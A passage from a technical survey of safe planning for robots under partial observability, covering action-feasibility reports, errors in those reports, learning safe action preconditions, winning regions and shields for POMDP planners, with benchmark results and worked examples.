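The simulated helicopter mission, with 3,073 states, gave a similar result. In 30,000 simulated missions after two hours of planning, PBVI's policy landed beside the right car 30.8% of the time and PCVI1's 31.8%. Only about 33% of missions could succeed at all. Each of the three zones contains the right car with probability 1/4 and is safe for landing with probability 1/2, so it allows a successful landing with probability 1/8, and at least one zone does so with probability 1 − (7/8)³. PCVI1 therefore succeeded in about 96% of the missions that could succeed. The faster PCVI2, which ignores the differences between future reports, succeeded in only 12.9%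 of all missions, or 39% of those that could succeed.

### When the solver makes mistakes

The restriction was more useful where a solver performed badly. Ponzoni Carvalho Chanel generated random grids from 10 × 10 to 30 × 30 cells, with a reward of 10 for reaching the goal and penalties of 0.01 per move and 100 for moving into an obstacle. PBVI with the report never took an infeasible action. HSVI had the same report, but for some grid sizes its policies drove the robot into obstacles and earned clearly negative rewards.

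She blames HSVI's search heuristic and concludes that a penalty of 100 was too small for this solver. It was large enough for an optimal policy, which needs a penalty of only about 10 by the bound in the previous section. The result is also odd for HSVI, because the policy associated with its lower bound earns at least that bound on average. A converged run should therefore not have produced a policy with a clearly negative reward when a good one was available. The solver may have stopped too early, or the implementation may have had an error. In either case, PCVI would have kept the robot away from the obstacles.

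A modified RockSample, with holes in the ground and an unknown starting position, provides some evidence that the restriction can also raise rewards. PBVI performed poorly even with the report. It had optimized its policy for 3,000 sampled beliefs, and some simulated runs reached beliefs for which it had not optimized an action. PCVI1 came close to HSVI's reward on the 4 × 4 and 5 × 5 grids.

### Does the report increase computation time?

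Carvalho Chanel and colleagues state that the additional information step does not increase computation time. In the French version, Ponzoni Carvalho Chanel and colleagues repeat this but also write that the safety guarantee necessarily has a computational cost. The planning times, in seconds, support neither statement without qualification:

| Problem | PBVI | HSVI2 | PCVI, support only | PCVI, report | PCVI, both |
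|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze4x3 | 5.9 | 65 | 8.3 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| maze4x5x2 | 192 | 14 | 373 | 44 | 54 |
| hallway | 1,747 | 2,729 | 3,140 | 1,305 | 1,670 |
| hallway2 | 4,489 | 313 | 6,236 | 974 | 978 |
| aircraft | 114 | 0.07 | 143 | 129 | 120 |
| iff | 5,839 | 2,839 | 10,322 | 4,093 | 7,480 |
| tiger-grid | 2,343 | 5,432 | 2,295 | 1,046 | 842 |
| RockSample 4x4 | 15,893 | 1.1 | 5,683 | 8,423 | 26,922 |

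PBVI is the fairest comparison, because PCVI is an adaptation of it. PCVI with the report was faster than PBVI in seven problems and 13% slower in the aircraft problem. The version with both was slower than PBVI in three problems. PCVI with the report was slower than HSVI2 in five of the eight problems, and in RockSample it took about 8,000 times as long and obtained less reward. Ponzoni Carvalho Chanel later called comparisons of planning time with HSVI not entirely fair, since PCVI has no heuristic search, and suggested building a version of HSVI for AC-POMDPs.

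Much of the time saved in the 2011 experiments also seems to come from the information. The support-only version was slower than PBVI in six problems. A report removes many states from the belief, which can make the value function simpler. In maze4x3, for example, PCVI needed 3 alpha-vectors with the report and 27 without it.

Both planners in the 2013 experiments had the report, so the results show that the restriction saved time separately from the report. In maze4x5x2, PBVI took 1.5 seconds to bring the change in value between rounds down to 0.2, while PCVI1 took 0.65 seconds. On the random grids, PCVI1 was about twice as fast as PBVI, and PCVI2 was about 20 times as fast. Part of this advantage comes from the waiting action, which only PBVI had to evaluate.

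### From simulations to real robots

In all these experiments, the simulator followed the same model as the planner, and the reports were always correct. The experiments therefore did not test the effects of faulty detectors, wrong transition probabilities or missing preconditions. The problems were also small. A real robot may have many more possible states and feasible sets, and PCVI1's planning time already grew exponentially with the size of the RockSample grid.

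Ponzoni Carvalho Chanel also reports a flight with a real helicopter. The flight used an ordinary POMDP and tested another part of her thesis, a method for continuing to plan while the helicopter carries out its current action.

Chanel and Teichteil-Königsbuch reported benefits over equivalent POMDPs on robotic benchmarks in 2013, but there is no well-known independent replication. *Online Planning in POMDPs with State-Requests* (2024) presents a related model in which the agent can request the full state before each action. It likewise argues that converting the problem into an ordinary POMDP overlooks useful structure. The main difference is that each request reduces the agent's reward, so the planner must decide when the information is worth the loss. In the one-move cliff example, the robot should give up at most 5 units of reward for a feasibility report. Learning the exact cell would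 be worth no more, because the report already distinguishes cell 1 from cell 3.

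## Where feasibility information comes from and what happens when it is wrong

Outside a simulator, a robot has to get its report U from a source that can make mistakes. The source may list an infeasible action or leave out a feasible one.

An agent in an AC-POMDP is safe if it chooses from the reported set U and every action in U is feasible. Leaving a feasible action out of U therefore preserves the safety guarantee, but including an infeasible one breaks it. The belief update requires U to equal A(s), the full set of feasible actions. Suppose the cliff robot is in cell 3, where east, west and south are feasible, and receives the report {east}. The update places it in cell 1, the only cell with that feasible set. The robot is now wrong about its position, but going east is still safe.

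### Execution controllers

Carvalho Chanel and colleagues expected feasibility information to come from an execution controller, a program separate from the planner that keeps the robot from damaging itself. Robots at LAAS, a laboratory in Toulouse, have such controllers. A planning layer produces tasks, an executive layer turns them into requests, and a functional layer operates the hardware. *A Verifiable and Correct-by-Construction Controller for Robot Functional Levels* (2013) describes an early LAAS controller as a "filter" that enforced constraints between requests. A filter responds only after the planner has made a request, but the AC-POMDP needs the whole feasible set beforehand. A designer could let the planner query the filter about every action without executing any.

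Powell, Arlat and colleagues tested the protection in Dala, an experimental planetary rover (*Testing the Input Timing Robustness of Real-time Control Software for Autonomous Systems*). One of the protection's preconditions is that a software module must be initialised before it carries out a request. The controller can check this from its own record of requests and replies, but it has no such record of whether there is ground to the south.

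Powell and colleagues took a valid mission script and randomly deleted, inserted or reordered requests. They then ran 293 altered scripts on a simulated rover with three versions of the functional layer. When a safety rule required the software to intervene, the three versions did so 93.1%, 96.3% and 99.7% of the time. The second version never enforced the rule that certain activities must finish before another may start, because its developers had accidentally left the rule out. Powell and colleagues attribute the third version's 0.3% shortfall to their test, which could misjudge the order of events that were close together.

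A correct report can also become outdated before the robot acts. *Cross-layer Formal Verification of Robotic Systems* (2024) models robot software in which the executive layer checks a skill's precondition, and the functional layer then makes its own check before the skill starts. The software also monitors some conditions while the skill runs.

*ROSClaw* (2026) places a similar layer between language models and robots. It gives the language model a list of available tools and checks each request before execution. The paper calls these checks "enforced invariants, not formal safety certificates" and leaves collision avoidance to other software.

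### Sensors and perception models

When the report comes from a sensor, a program usually has to interpret the readings, and it can misinterpret them. Carvalho Chanel, Teichteil-Königsbuch and Lesire (2013), in *Multi-Target Detection and Recognition by UAVs Using Online POMDPs*, measured the errors of such a program for a drone that had to land beside a particular model of car. They ran it on more than 500 images for each state. In one state with a car of model A, it identified the model correctly 68% of the time, incorrectly 20% and not at all 12%. It failed to detect the car in 0.6% of cases. The planner treated these outputs as ordinary observations, so it could respond to an uncertain one by taking another picture, whereas an AC-POMDP would treat each output as certain.

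Errors also add up when a precondition combines several facts. *SkillWrapper* (2025) used a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, to judge facts about a robot's surroundings. The model's accuracy on individual facts ranged from 60% to 100%. Even if a detector were 98% accurate on each of six facts, with independent errors, it would get all six right only 89% of the time.

### Trying an action to see whether it works

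A robot can learn from a failed attempt, as a player does in Kriegspiel, provided that failure is harmless. Each attempt tests only one action, whereas a feasibility report covers all of them. The drone's designers ruled out learning by trial and error because the aircraft was too expensive to risk.

The robot must also recognise the outcome of each attempt. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) tested vision-language models on classifying the outcomes of robot attempts, and none exceeded about 63% accuracy with any of three robot policies. When the gripper had touched nothing, the models often classified the outcome as an attempted grasp.

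*Learning Partially Observable Deterministic Action Models* (2014) gives efficient algorithms for two cases. In one, the preconditions are already known and the learner observes which actions fail. In the other, every action succeeds, for example because an expert performs it. Expert runs are safer when a failed action could be dangerous, such as near a cliff, but they never directly show which actions are infeasible.

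### Preconditions learned from successful runs

A cautious learner can still use such runs by treating everything they have not ruled out as a possible precondition. *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models* (2017) introduced this approach for problems with "no tolerance for execution failure". Le, Juba and Stern (2024), in *Learning Safe Action Models with Partial Observability*, extended it to runs in which some facts are hidden. Their simpler algorithm, PI-SAM, works as follows:

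1. For each action, assume that every fact and its opposite are preconditions, and that the action has no effects. This rules out the action everywhere.
2. Go through the recorded uses of the action, considering only facts whose values are visible both before and after it.
3. If a fact was true before the action, remove its opposite from the preconditions. If it was false, remove the fact itself.
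4. If a fact changed, record its new value as an effect.

Suppose the way south from cell 3 crosses a drawbridge, and the robot may go south only when the bridge is down. Two recorded crossings succeeded, and none of these facts changed during them:

| Crossing | Bridge down | Fog | Battery full |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | hidden |
| B | hidden | no | yes |

Crossing A rules out "bridge up" and "no fog" as preconditions. Crossing B rules out "fog" and "battery not full". The learned preconditions are therefore "bridge down" and "battery full". The battery condition is unnecessary, but it will remain until the robot has a record of a crossing on a partly charged battery. The bridge condition will always remain, because no crossing can succeed with the bridge up.

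Step 2 requires a fact to be visible after the action as well because the learner also has to predict effects. If a fact was false before the action and hidden after it, the learner can't tell whether the action made it true. Allowing the action in that situation could lead the planner to rely on a wrong prediction later.

Le and colleagues call a learned model safe if every action it allows in a state is actually applicable there and every plan that reaches a goal according to the model actually reaches it. PI-SAM's models are safe no matter how few runs it has seen, and the amount of data affects only how many problems they can solve. For example, if a fact is hidden in every run, PI-SAM can never rule it out as a precondition, so its model allows no actions.

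To exclude such cases, Le and colleagues assume a minimum visibility η. Whenever an action succeeds while a fact or its opposite is false, and that condition was not a precondition, its value must be visible before and after with probability at least η. They then prove that

m ≥ [2 ln 3 · |A| · |F| + ln(1/δ)] / (εη)

runs are enough, where |A| is the number of actions and |F| the number of facts. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned model will then fail to solve at most a fraction ε of new problems of the same kind. For 4 actions, 5 facts, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this gives 470 runs if everything is visible and 1,878 if η = 0.25.

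Far less data was enough in practice. For the puzzle game Sokoban, the learner found the right preconditions from 6 recorded actions when every fact was visible. It needed 55 when each fact was visible with probability 0.3, and 563 when the probability was 0.1. These numbers grew by factors of roughly 1/0.3² and 1/0.1², because a fact has to be visible twice.

In tests on ten planning domains, PI-SAM never allowed an invalid action, and it allowed between 80% and 100% of the valid ones. FAMA is an earlier algorithm without a safety guarantee. In a transport domain with 30% visibility, 23% of the actions FAMA allowed were invalid, and it blocked 20% of the valid ones, compared with PI-SAM's 17%. Safe learning can be much more restrictive when preconditions involve numbers. In one domain in *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* (2023), the safely learned actions were applicable in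 at most 36% of the states tested.

Le and colleagues' second algorithm, EPI-SAM, also combines evidence across several steps. If a fact was false before two actions, hidden between them and true afterwards, at least one of the actions must have made it true. EPI-SAM passes this uncertainty to a planner, which looks for plans that work in every case consistent with the data. Le and colleagues prove that no safe method can solve more problems from the same data, so any remaining caution is due to limits in the data.

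The guarantee assumes that every visible value is correct. A single false reading of "bridge up" during a successful crossing would permanently remove the bridge condition. If each crossing had a 1% chance of such an error, there would be a 95% chance of losing the condition within 300 crossings, so more data would make the model less safe. *Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) presents a method that learns from images and represents uncertainty about perception separately from uncertainty about the actions. This is more realistic for a robot with a camera, but the preconditions it learns are probable rather than certain.

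Learned preconditions also can't replace the feasibility report, because the robot still needs a sensor to find out whether the bridge is down.

### Robots that predict feasibility

Recent systems often skip explicit preconditions and train a network to judge a proposed action directly. *Pre-VLA* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026) does this for a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The model proposes five movements at a time, and a second network estimates whether they are valid. If the network rejects them, the model proposes another set, up to five sets in total.

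On a separate test set, the checker passed 2.0% of invalid proposals and rejected 4.9% of valid ones. A cruder version that thresholded the raw scores had error rates of 8.4% and 32.7%. In simulated manipulation tasks, the checker raised the average success rate from 30.8% to 37.6%. Choosing at random among several proposals gave no consistent improvement, so the gain came from the checking.

These error rates do not measure feasibility as defined here, because Sun and colleagues labelled proposals using another network's estimate of how well the task would go afterwards, together with penalties for failures. A harmless but unhelpful movement could therefore count as invalid. The checker improves the robot's choices but does not guarantee that they are feasible, since it does not operate during the first 20 time steps, and if it rejects all five proposals, the robot carries out the one with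 the best predicted outcome.

*HELM* (2026) also predicts failure before execution, but its predictor uses a memory of the task in addition to the current image. An image may show that the robot can place an object without showing that it has already done so.

Other systems check specific conditions. *Instruction-Augmented Long-Horizon Planning* (2025) gives a language-model planner feedback on six of them, including whether the robot can detect, reach and grasp an object. It distinguishes infeasible actions from feasible ones that fail, such as when the robot makes a navigation error on a clear path. *LLM-GROP* (2025) trains a feasibility predictor on simulated attempts to drive to a table and put down an object. It assumes there is enough room to pick up objects from other tables, so its predictions do not cover picking up.

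### How much risk a noisy report leaves

Suppose an action is infeasible with prior probability q. The report lists it with probability f if it is infeasible, and omits it with probability g if it is feasible. By Bayes' rule,

P(infeasible | listed) = qf / [qf + (1 − q)(1 − g)]

With q = 0.2, f = 0.05 and g = 0, this is 0.01/0.81 = 1/81, or about 1.2%.

In one cliff-path example, a robot is in cell 1 with probability 0.2 and in cell 3 with probability 0.8. In cell 3 the report is always {east, west, south}, which is correct. In cell 1 the correct report is {east}, but the robot receives {east, west, south} with probability 0.05. After receiving {east, west, south}, the robot is still in cell 1 with probability 1/81, where going south would be fatal. The AC-POMDP's update sets this probability to zero.

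If the robot takes a risk of 1/81 at each of 50 steps, and the risks are independent, it chooses at least one infeasible action with probability 1 − (80/81)⁵⁰, or 46%. If they are not independent, the total can be higher or lower, but never above 50/81, or 62%. With q = 0.2 and g = 0, other values of f give:

| f | Risk per step | Risk over 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.2% | 46% |
| 0.02 | 0.50% | 22% |
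| 0.001 | 0.025% | 1.2% |

Keeping the total below 1% requires f to be about 0.0008. To establish this with 95% confidence, a tester would have to present the detector with about 3,700 infeasible actions and see it catch every one.

A second report helps if its errors are independent of the first report's errors. When both reports list the action, the risk per step falls to 0.06%, and the risk over 50 steps to 3.1%. If fog causes both detectors to make the same errors, the second report adds no information. The planner can also increase the risk by favoring actions that were listed in error, since a shortcut across a gap may rank highest when the detector has missed the gap.

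A planner can account for the noise by replacing the indicator I(U, s) in the belief update with the probability of receiving report U in state s. The report then works like any other noisy observation. States with different feasible sets can remain in the belief's support, so choosing an action from U no longer guarantees that it is feasible. To be certain, the robot has to return to the strict rule, which here excludes south no matter how many reports list it. Otherwise it can only limit the probability of failure, as a chance constraint does.

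The original guarantee still holds if f = 0, even when g is above zero. A designer who can't build an exact detector should therefore try to build one that never lists an infeasible action, and change the belief update to allow for omissions.

### Wrongly allowing and wrongly blocking

*Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024) makes the same distinction for learned preconditions. Its pessimistic models never allow a wrong step, and it also constructs complete models, which keep every valid plan available. The systems described above made the two errors at these rates:

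| System | Infeasible actions allowed | Feasible actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Dala, original software | 6.9% | 0.1% |
| Dala, final version | 0.3% | 0% |
| PI-SAM, 30% visibility | 0% | 0–17%, depending on the domain |
| Pre-VLA, raw scores | 8.4% | 32.7% |
| Pre-VLA, final version | 2.0% | 4.9% |

The tests differ too much to rank the systems from the table, but the table shows that better design can reduce wrong permissions and wrong refusals at once. For a given detector, a stricter threshold usually leads to fewer wrong permissions but more wrong refusals.

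Blocking a feasible action may only force a detour, but it is more serious when the robot has few alternatives. Suppose a detector blocks each feasible action independently with probability 0.049. In cell 3, which has three feasible actions, it blocks all of them about once in 8,500 reports. In cell 1, where only east is feasible, it leaves the robot with no action in 4.9% of reports.

### An action that is always feasible

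A faulty detector can report that no action is feasible. Carvalho Chanel and colleagues rule out such a report because their planner considers only non-empty sets of actions, but this restriction does not constrain the detector. The system therefore needs at least one action that is feasible in every state and that no report can remove.

The obvious option is to wait. If the detector's errors are independent between steps, a robot in cell 1 that waits whenever east is blocked loses only about 0.05 steps on average before it can move. If the detector has a permanent fault, the robot stays safe but waits forever unless someone notices and helps.

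*Evidence-Gated Task and Motion Planning with Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a vision-language model to inspect a kitchen and decide whether the robot should plan its task, gather more evidence or halt. Halting is useful only if the robot can stop safely, and gathering evidence may require actions that are not always feasible.

The drone software of Carvalho Chanel and colleagues returns a default action when the planner has none ready in time, but that action can still be infeasible or unsafe. *Physical AI* (2026) describes a stronger arrangement, in which a monitor can hand control to a fallback that engineers have verified in advance. The safety guarantee depends on the physical model, the measurements, the region from which the fallback can recover, and whether the monitor reacts in time.

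Even waiting may be infeasible for a drone with an empty battery or a robot on a railway crossing. Waiting can also be harmless now but use up the time or energy needed to get away. Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* that a permissible move may leave no route to safe completion, and a report of the currently feasible actions does not show this.

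## Actions that are feasible now but lead to disaster later

Suppose the cliff path again has a fourth cell at its far end, where only west is feasible. As before, the feasible sets in cells 1, 2 and 3 are {east}, {east, west} and {east, west, south}. A feasible move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the robot where it is. The robot knows that it starts in cell 1, and goes east three times without any useful observation:

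| Moves made | Cells the robot may be in | Actions feasible in all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | east |
| 1 | 1, 2 | east |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | east |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | none |

All three moves satisfy the strict rule, which allows an action only if it is feasible in every state in the belief's support. After the third move, the robot is in cell 4 with probability 0.512 and in cell 1 with probability 0.008, and any further move may be fatal. The strict rule cannot prevent this because it checks one move at a time. East was the only action it allowed at each step, so a robot that has to keep moving could not avoid this situation once it was in cell 1.

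### Winning regions

Junges and colleagues express safety over time as a reach-avoid requirement. The modeller chooses a set of goal states and a set of states to avoid, and the policy must reach the goal with probability one and enter an avoid state with probability zero. A belief support is winning if some policy meets both conditions when starting from it. A winning region is a set of winning supports, and the maximal winning region contains every winning support.

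Here the state to avoid is the bottom of the cliff, and the goal lies south of cell 3. Let the robot also have the action look from an earlier section, which is feasible everywhere and reveals without error whether there is a drop to the south. Of the 15 non-empty sets of cells, nine are then winning:

- {1, 2, 3} and all its subsets. The robot follows the plan from that section, looking before each move and going east until there is no drop.
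- {4} and {3, 4}. The robot does the same but goes west instead of east.

The other six sets contain cell 4 together with cell 1 or 2. From {2, 4}, for example, west is feasible in both cells but could leave the robot in any of the four cells. If the robot then looks and finds a drop, it may be in cell 1, 2 or 4, and no move is safe in all three.

Every subset of a winning support is also winning, because a policy that works from all the states in a set works from any of them. A program therefore needs to store only the winning supports that are not contained in larger ones, here {1, 2, 3} and {3, 4}.

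The robot can avoid falling by repeating the look action forever. Junges and colleagues call a set of supports deadlock-free if some action always keeps the agent inside the set, and the set of all 15 supports is deadlock-free. In a productive set, each support must also have a path to the goal. The support {1, 2, 4} belongs to no productive set, because a robot there can stay safe but has no safe path to the goal.

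### Why the probabilities do not matter

If two beliefs have the same support, either both are winning or neither is. For the avoid condition, this follows from the proof behind the strict rule, because any positive probability of a fall violates the requirement. For the goal, suppose that a policy always has at least some positive probability p of reaching it within the next n steps, whichever state in the support is the true one. The probability that the policy fails in k attempts of n steps each is at most (1 − p)ᵏ, which approaches zero as k grows. The robot therefore reaches the goal with probability 1, and p affects only how long it takes.

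The cliff path therefore has the same winning region whether a move fails with probability 0.2 or 0.002. A modeller needs to know which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. However, a one-in-a-billion slip restricts the robot as much as a common one.

A path to the goal must exist from every state in the support. Suppose cell 3b looks exactly like cell 3, but a locked gate blocks the way south, so a robot that tries to go south from 3b stays where it is. A robot that may be in either cell can keep trying, since each failure might be an ordinary slip. On a graph whose nodes are belief supports, every attempt leads either to the goal or back to {3, 3b}, so repeated attempts appear certain to succeed, but a robot in cell 3b will never get through. Junges and colleagues treat the problem on this graph as equivalent to the original one, which is too optimistic in such cases.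 Their main algorithm avoids the error by requiring a path from each state separately.

### Why the problem is EXPTIME-complete

A POMDP with n states can have up to 2ⁿ − 1 belief supports. An algorithm can solve the problem in time exponential in n by examining all of them, each paired with the possible true states. Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger proved in 2010 that the problem is also at least as hard as every problem solvable in exponential time, so it is EXPTIME-complete. No algorithm can solve every instance in polynomial time, and this limit does not depend on an unproved conjecture such as P ≠ NP.

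Reach-avoid problems are difficult because their policies can need an amount of memory exponential in the number of states. For example, suppose an agent must report, step by step, the run of a computer with n memory cells. The hidden state stores the content of just one cell, chosen at random, so the POMDP stays small. If a report contradicts that content, the agent moves to an avoid state. Because the agent doesn't know which cell is stored, any false report risks leading to an avoid state, and a policy that must never fail has to keep track of all n cells.

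### Building a region backwards from the goal

Junges and colleagues avoid listing all the supports by searching for simple policies with a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values satisfying a set of logical constraints. Their final version uses an extended solver that also handles numbers. It works as follows:

1. Start with a region that contains only the goal.
2. Ask the solver for a policy that chooses actions from the latest observation alone and wins from some support not yet in the region. The constraints require that the policy can't reach an avoid state. They also give every state it can reach a number, and require some possible next state to have a lower number, which ensures a path to the goal.
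3. Add the new supports to the region. From then on, treat reaching any support in the region as a success, because a winning policy from there is already known.
4. Repeat until the solver finds nothing new.

Suppose the observation on the cliff path includes the result of the latest look. The solver might first find the policy that goes east whenever there is a drop, which wins from {1, 2, 3}. In the next round it could find the policy that goes west, which wins from {3, 4}.

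Step 3 is a shortcut that lets the method find policies that need memory. Junges and colleagues illustrate this with a small maze in which three cells look alike. The goal is south of the middle cell, and traps are south of the outer two. A robot that may be in either outer cell must go north, walk round to the middle and then go south. A policy based only on the latest observation can't do this, because it would have to prescribe both north and south for the same observation. Once the region contains the two top corners, however, the robot only has to go north to reach one of them, and it can then follow the known policy to the goal.

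Every intermediate region is safe to use, so a modeller can stop early. The final region may still miss some winning supports, because the solver searches only for policies of a simple form. Proving that a support is not winning would mean ruling out a doubly exponential number of policies. Allowing policies more memory makes the method complete, but also much slower.

In tests with a 15-minute limit, the method finished all 12 benchmark problems, taking between 2 seconds and 12.6 minutes. A standard model checker applied to the graph of supports finished only three. A rock-collecting problem with 816 states had the most supports, about 8 × 10²⁵. Junges and colleagues report that the regions they found on these benchmarks were maximal.

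The region can be much smaller if the solver stops early. In the same rock-collecting problem, it contained about 2 × 10¹³ supports when the solver first found a policy for the starting position, and nearly all 8 × 10²⁵ when the solver finished. In other problems, even the final region contains only a small fraction of the supports. It contained about one in 700,000 in a problem where a robot has to intercept another agent before it escapes.

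### From a region to a shield

A shield allows an action at a support only if every support that could follow is in the winning region. For the cliff robot with the look action, this gives:

| Cells the robot may be in | Strict rule allows | Shield allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | east, look | east, look |
| 1, 2 | east, look | east, look |
| 1, 2, 3 | east, look | look |
| 2, 3 | east, west, look | west, look |
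| 3, 4 | west, look | look |
| 3 | east, west, south, look | east, west, south, look |

The third row shows the move that led to trouble at the start of this section. Moving east is feasible in all three cells, but the shield blocks it because the robot could end up anywhere on the path. Looking narrows the robot's possible positions to either cell 3 alone or cells 1 and 2, and the shield then allows it to move again.

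The shield allows any policy that stays inside the region, including one that only looks. To guarantee that the agent reaches the goal, Junges and colleagues assume that its policy is fair, meaning that if a support keeps recurring, the agent tries every allowed action there infinitely often. An agent that chooses at random among the allowed actions satisfies this, as do most agents that are still learning. If the agent only has to stay safe, a deadlock-free region is enough, even without fairness.

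### Shields inside a tree search

A shield rules out unacceptable actions, and a planner chooses among the rest. In *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding*, Sheng, Parker and Feng (2023) add shields to POMCP, a Monte Carlo planner that represents its belief as a set of sampled states, or particles. They compute the regions in advance using the method of Junges and colleagues.

In one example, a robot on a slippery grid moves one cell with probability 0.8 and two cells otherwise. It could be in the second or third cell of the top row. Moving east could take it to the third, fourth or fifth cell, and there is an obstacle in the fifth, so the shield blocks that move.

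The planner can apply this check before or during the search. Pruning the blocked actions beforehand still leaves unsafe moves in the simulated future, and these distort the estimated values. The planner can instead check every action during the search and cut off a branch as soon as the simulated particles leave the winning region, so that the estimates come from safe continuations.

Computing a single region for a large problem may take too long, so Sheng and colleagues also divide the problem into parts, such as the rooms of a building. They first compute the region for the room that contains the goal. In a neighbouring room, the robot's target is any exit that leads into a region already computed. If a region grows, the algorithm updates the neighbouring regions, and it stops when no region changes.

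The combined region can be smaller than a single region for the whole building. For example, the only safe route from a cell may go back into the previous room and then forward again past an obstacle. Each room's part of the route depends on the other's being completed first, so the algorithm leaves the cell out.

The tests used three kinds of grid problem. In Refuel, a robot has to reach its destination without hitting an obstacle or running out of energy. In Rocksample, it has to avoid collecting dangerous rocks. Reaching the target earns 1,000, and most actions cost 1. These are average returns over 10 runs for four of the nine problems, with the time of the safety check in brackets:

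| Problem | No shield | One region (before) | One region (during) | Several regions (before) | Several regions (during) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, 9 × 9 | 974.0 | 944.0 | 962.0 | 939.3 | 964.0 |
| Refuel (9,6) | 741.9 | −261.6 | 904.5 | −259.6 | 760.8 |
| Refuel (12,8) | −199.0 | timed out | timed out | −248.4 | 933.6 |
| Rocksample (9,6) | 1,008.0 | timed out | timed out | −119.0 | 540.4 |

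No shielded run entered an unsafe state. Without a shield, the average number of unsafe occurrences ranged from 0.5 in one Rocksample problem to 192.1 in Refuel (12,8), which has a 12 × 12 grid and a battery capacity of 8. The second figure is probably so high because a robot with an empty battery can't move, so it stays in an unsafe state.

The single region could not be computed within one hour for three of the nine problems. One of these was Refuel (12,8), which has only 1,081 states, so the number of states alone does not predict the difficulty. Dividing the problem worked for all nine, including Rocksample (9,6), which has 1.2 million states. Planning each step took about as long with a shield as without one.

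Checking actions during the search gave higher returns than checking them beforehand in every problem, often by a wide margin. The negative returns show that robots whose actions were pruned only beforehand usually stayed safe without reaching the target. The shield kept the target reachable, but a planner with poor value estimates did not reach it during the run. In Rocksample (9,6), even the better shielded planner got about half the return of the unshielded one, which entered 1.9 unsafe states per run.

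### When a particle is missing

Sheng and colleagues write that their methods "successfully guarantee safety". In discussing correctness, however, they acknowledge that a set of particles may miss an unsafe state and that the guarantee requires a sufficiently large set, but they do not say how large it must be.

Sheng and colleagues draw 10,000 particles at the start of a run, but even a set this large can miss an unlikely state, as can happen when a planner tests preconditions against samples. A missing particle can only make the shield more permissive, because every subset of a winning support is also winning. The shield may then allow an action that is fatal in the missed state. Checking during the search has the same weakness, because the simulations may never produce an unlikely outcome.

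The experiments can't rule out such errors. The published averages cover 300 shielded runs across all problems and methods. Even with no unsafe state in any of those runs, the results are compatible with an average failure rate of 1% per run at the 95% confidence level.

An agent can avoid the problem by tracking the support separately from the particles. It can update the support without probabilities by collecting all the states that could follow from its last action and removing those that contradict the observation. Ajdarów, Brlej and Novotný (2023), in *Shielding in Resource-Constrained Goal POMDPs*, store the exact support at every node of the search tree, so the particles affect only the estimated returns.

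### Shields for limited resources

Ajdarów, Brlej and Novotný study agents that must reach a goal without running out of a resource such as battery charge. Unlike in Choudhury and colleagues' problem, the amount an action uses may depend on something hidden, as in the earlier muddy road example.

Ajdarów and colleagues compute a minimum resource level for each combination of support and action, and the shield allows the action only at or above that level. For example, the minimum for taking a road that may be muddy is 9 units if crossing mud takes 5 and the agent then needs 4 more to be sure of reaching a charger. Computing these minimums avoids including the resource level in the state, which would multiply the number of states by the battery's capacity. The algorithm also pairs each support with a guess at the true state to avoid the error that arose with the locked gate.

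The shield is exact, meaning that it blocks an action only if no safe policy that is certain to reach the goal would take it. The agent must know its resource level and recognise charging stations. If the battery gauge has a known maximum error, subtracting that error from the reading gives a safe estimate.

No agent with a shield ran out of its resource in any of the seven test problems. Without a shield, agents avoided running out in anywhere from 4% of runs, for an underwater vehicle on a 16 × 16 grid, to 99.9%. The shield usually also helped the agent reach its goal. On an 8 × 8 grid, the underwater vehicle reached its goal in 98% of runs with a shield and 60% without. The exception was an electric car in Manhattan, whose energy use depended on hidden traffic conditions. It reached its goal within the time allowed in 50% of runs with the shield and 56% without. The unshielded car took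 a faster route on which it ran out of charge in 1% of runs.

### Shields that accept some risk

All the shields so far enforce a zero probability of disaster, which may leave an agent with few allowed actions. Several other designs relax this requirement.

Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli derive shields from rules. As Sheng, Parker and Feng describe the method, an expert writes a template such as "move fast if the aisle is probably not cluttered", and an algorithm sets the probability threshold from records of the agent's past behaviour. The resulting rule might be that the robot moves fast only if the probability of clutter is below 7%. Such a threshold on beliefs blocks unusual choices but does not guarantee that the usual ones are safe.

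Moving people also make planning difficult, because nobody can list in advance everywhere they might go. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (Sheng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses a neural network to predict pedestrians' positions up to three steps ahead. Conformal prediction sets a safety margin around each prediction based on the network's recent errors. In the paper's example, the margin for the next step is the largest of the last 30 errors, 0.736 of a grid cell. At every step, the planner marks the cells that are too close to a predicted position, computes a winning region for the next three steps and searches within it.

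The target was a safety rate of 95%. In nine tests with 35 to 200 pedestrians, the robot achieved 95.1% to 98.8% with this shield and 87.2% to 94.4% without a shield. A shield that used the predictions without a margin met the target in only four tests. The guarantee applies to an average over time, so a robot that came too close to somebody at one step in twenty would still satisfy it. Because the region covers only three steps, the robot may also enter a position where it is trapped at the fourth step.

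*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any limit strictly between zero and one on the probability of failure over the whole run, some problems have no shield that enforces the limit without ever interfering with a policy that respects it, even if the agent sees the state. Suppose a coin toss sends an agent to one of two rooms, each with a safe exit and a fatal one, and the limit is 0.5. A policy that takes the fatal exit in only one room respects the limit, while a policy that takes it in both always fails. A shield observes only the room that the agent has entered, so it must either allow the fatal exit in both rooms, which permits the second policy, or block it in at least one, which interferes with a policy that respects the limit.

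This conflict disappears when the limit is zero, because one fatal exit breaks the requirement. For positive limits, Heck and colleagues construct shields that guarantee the limit while allowing as many policies as possible. In a small corridor problem with a limit of 0.2, a shield that tolerated no risk allowed 2% of a reward-seeking agent's choices. Their shield, built from records of past behaviour, allowed 97%, and the agent failed with probability 0.125.

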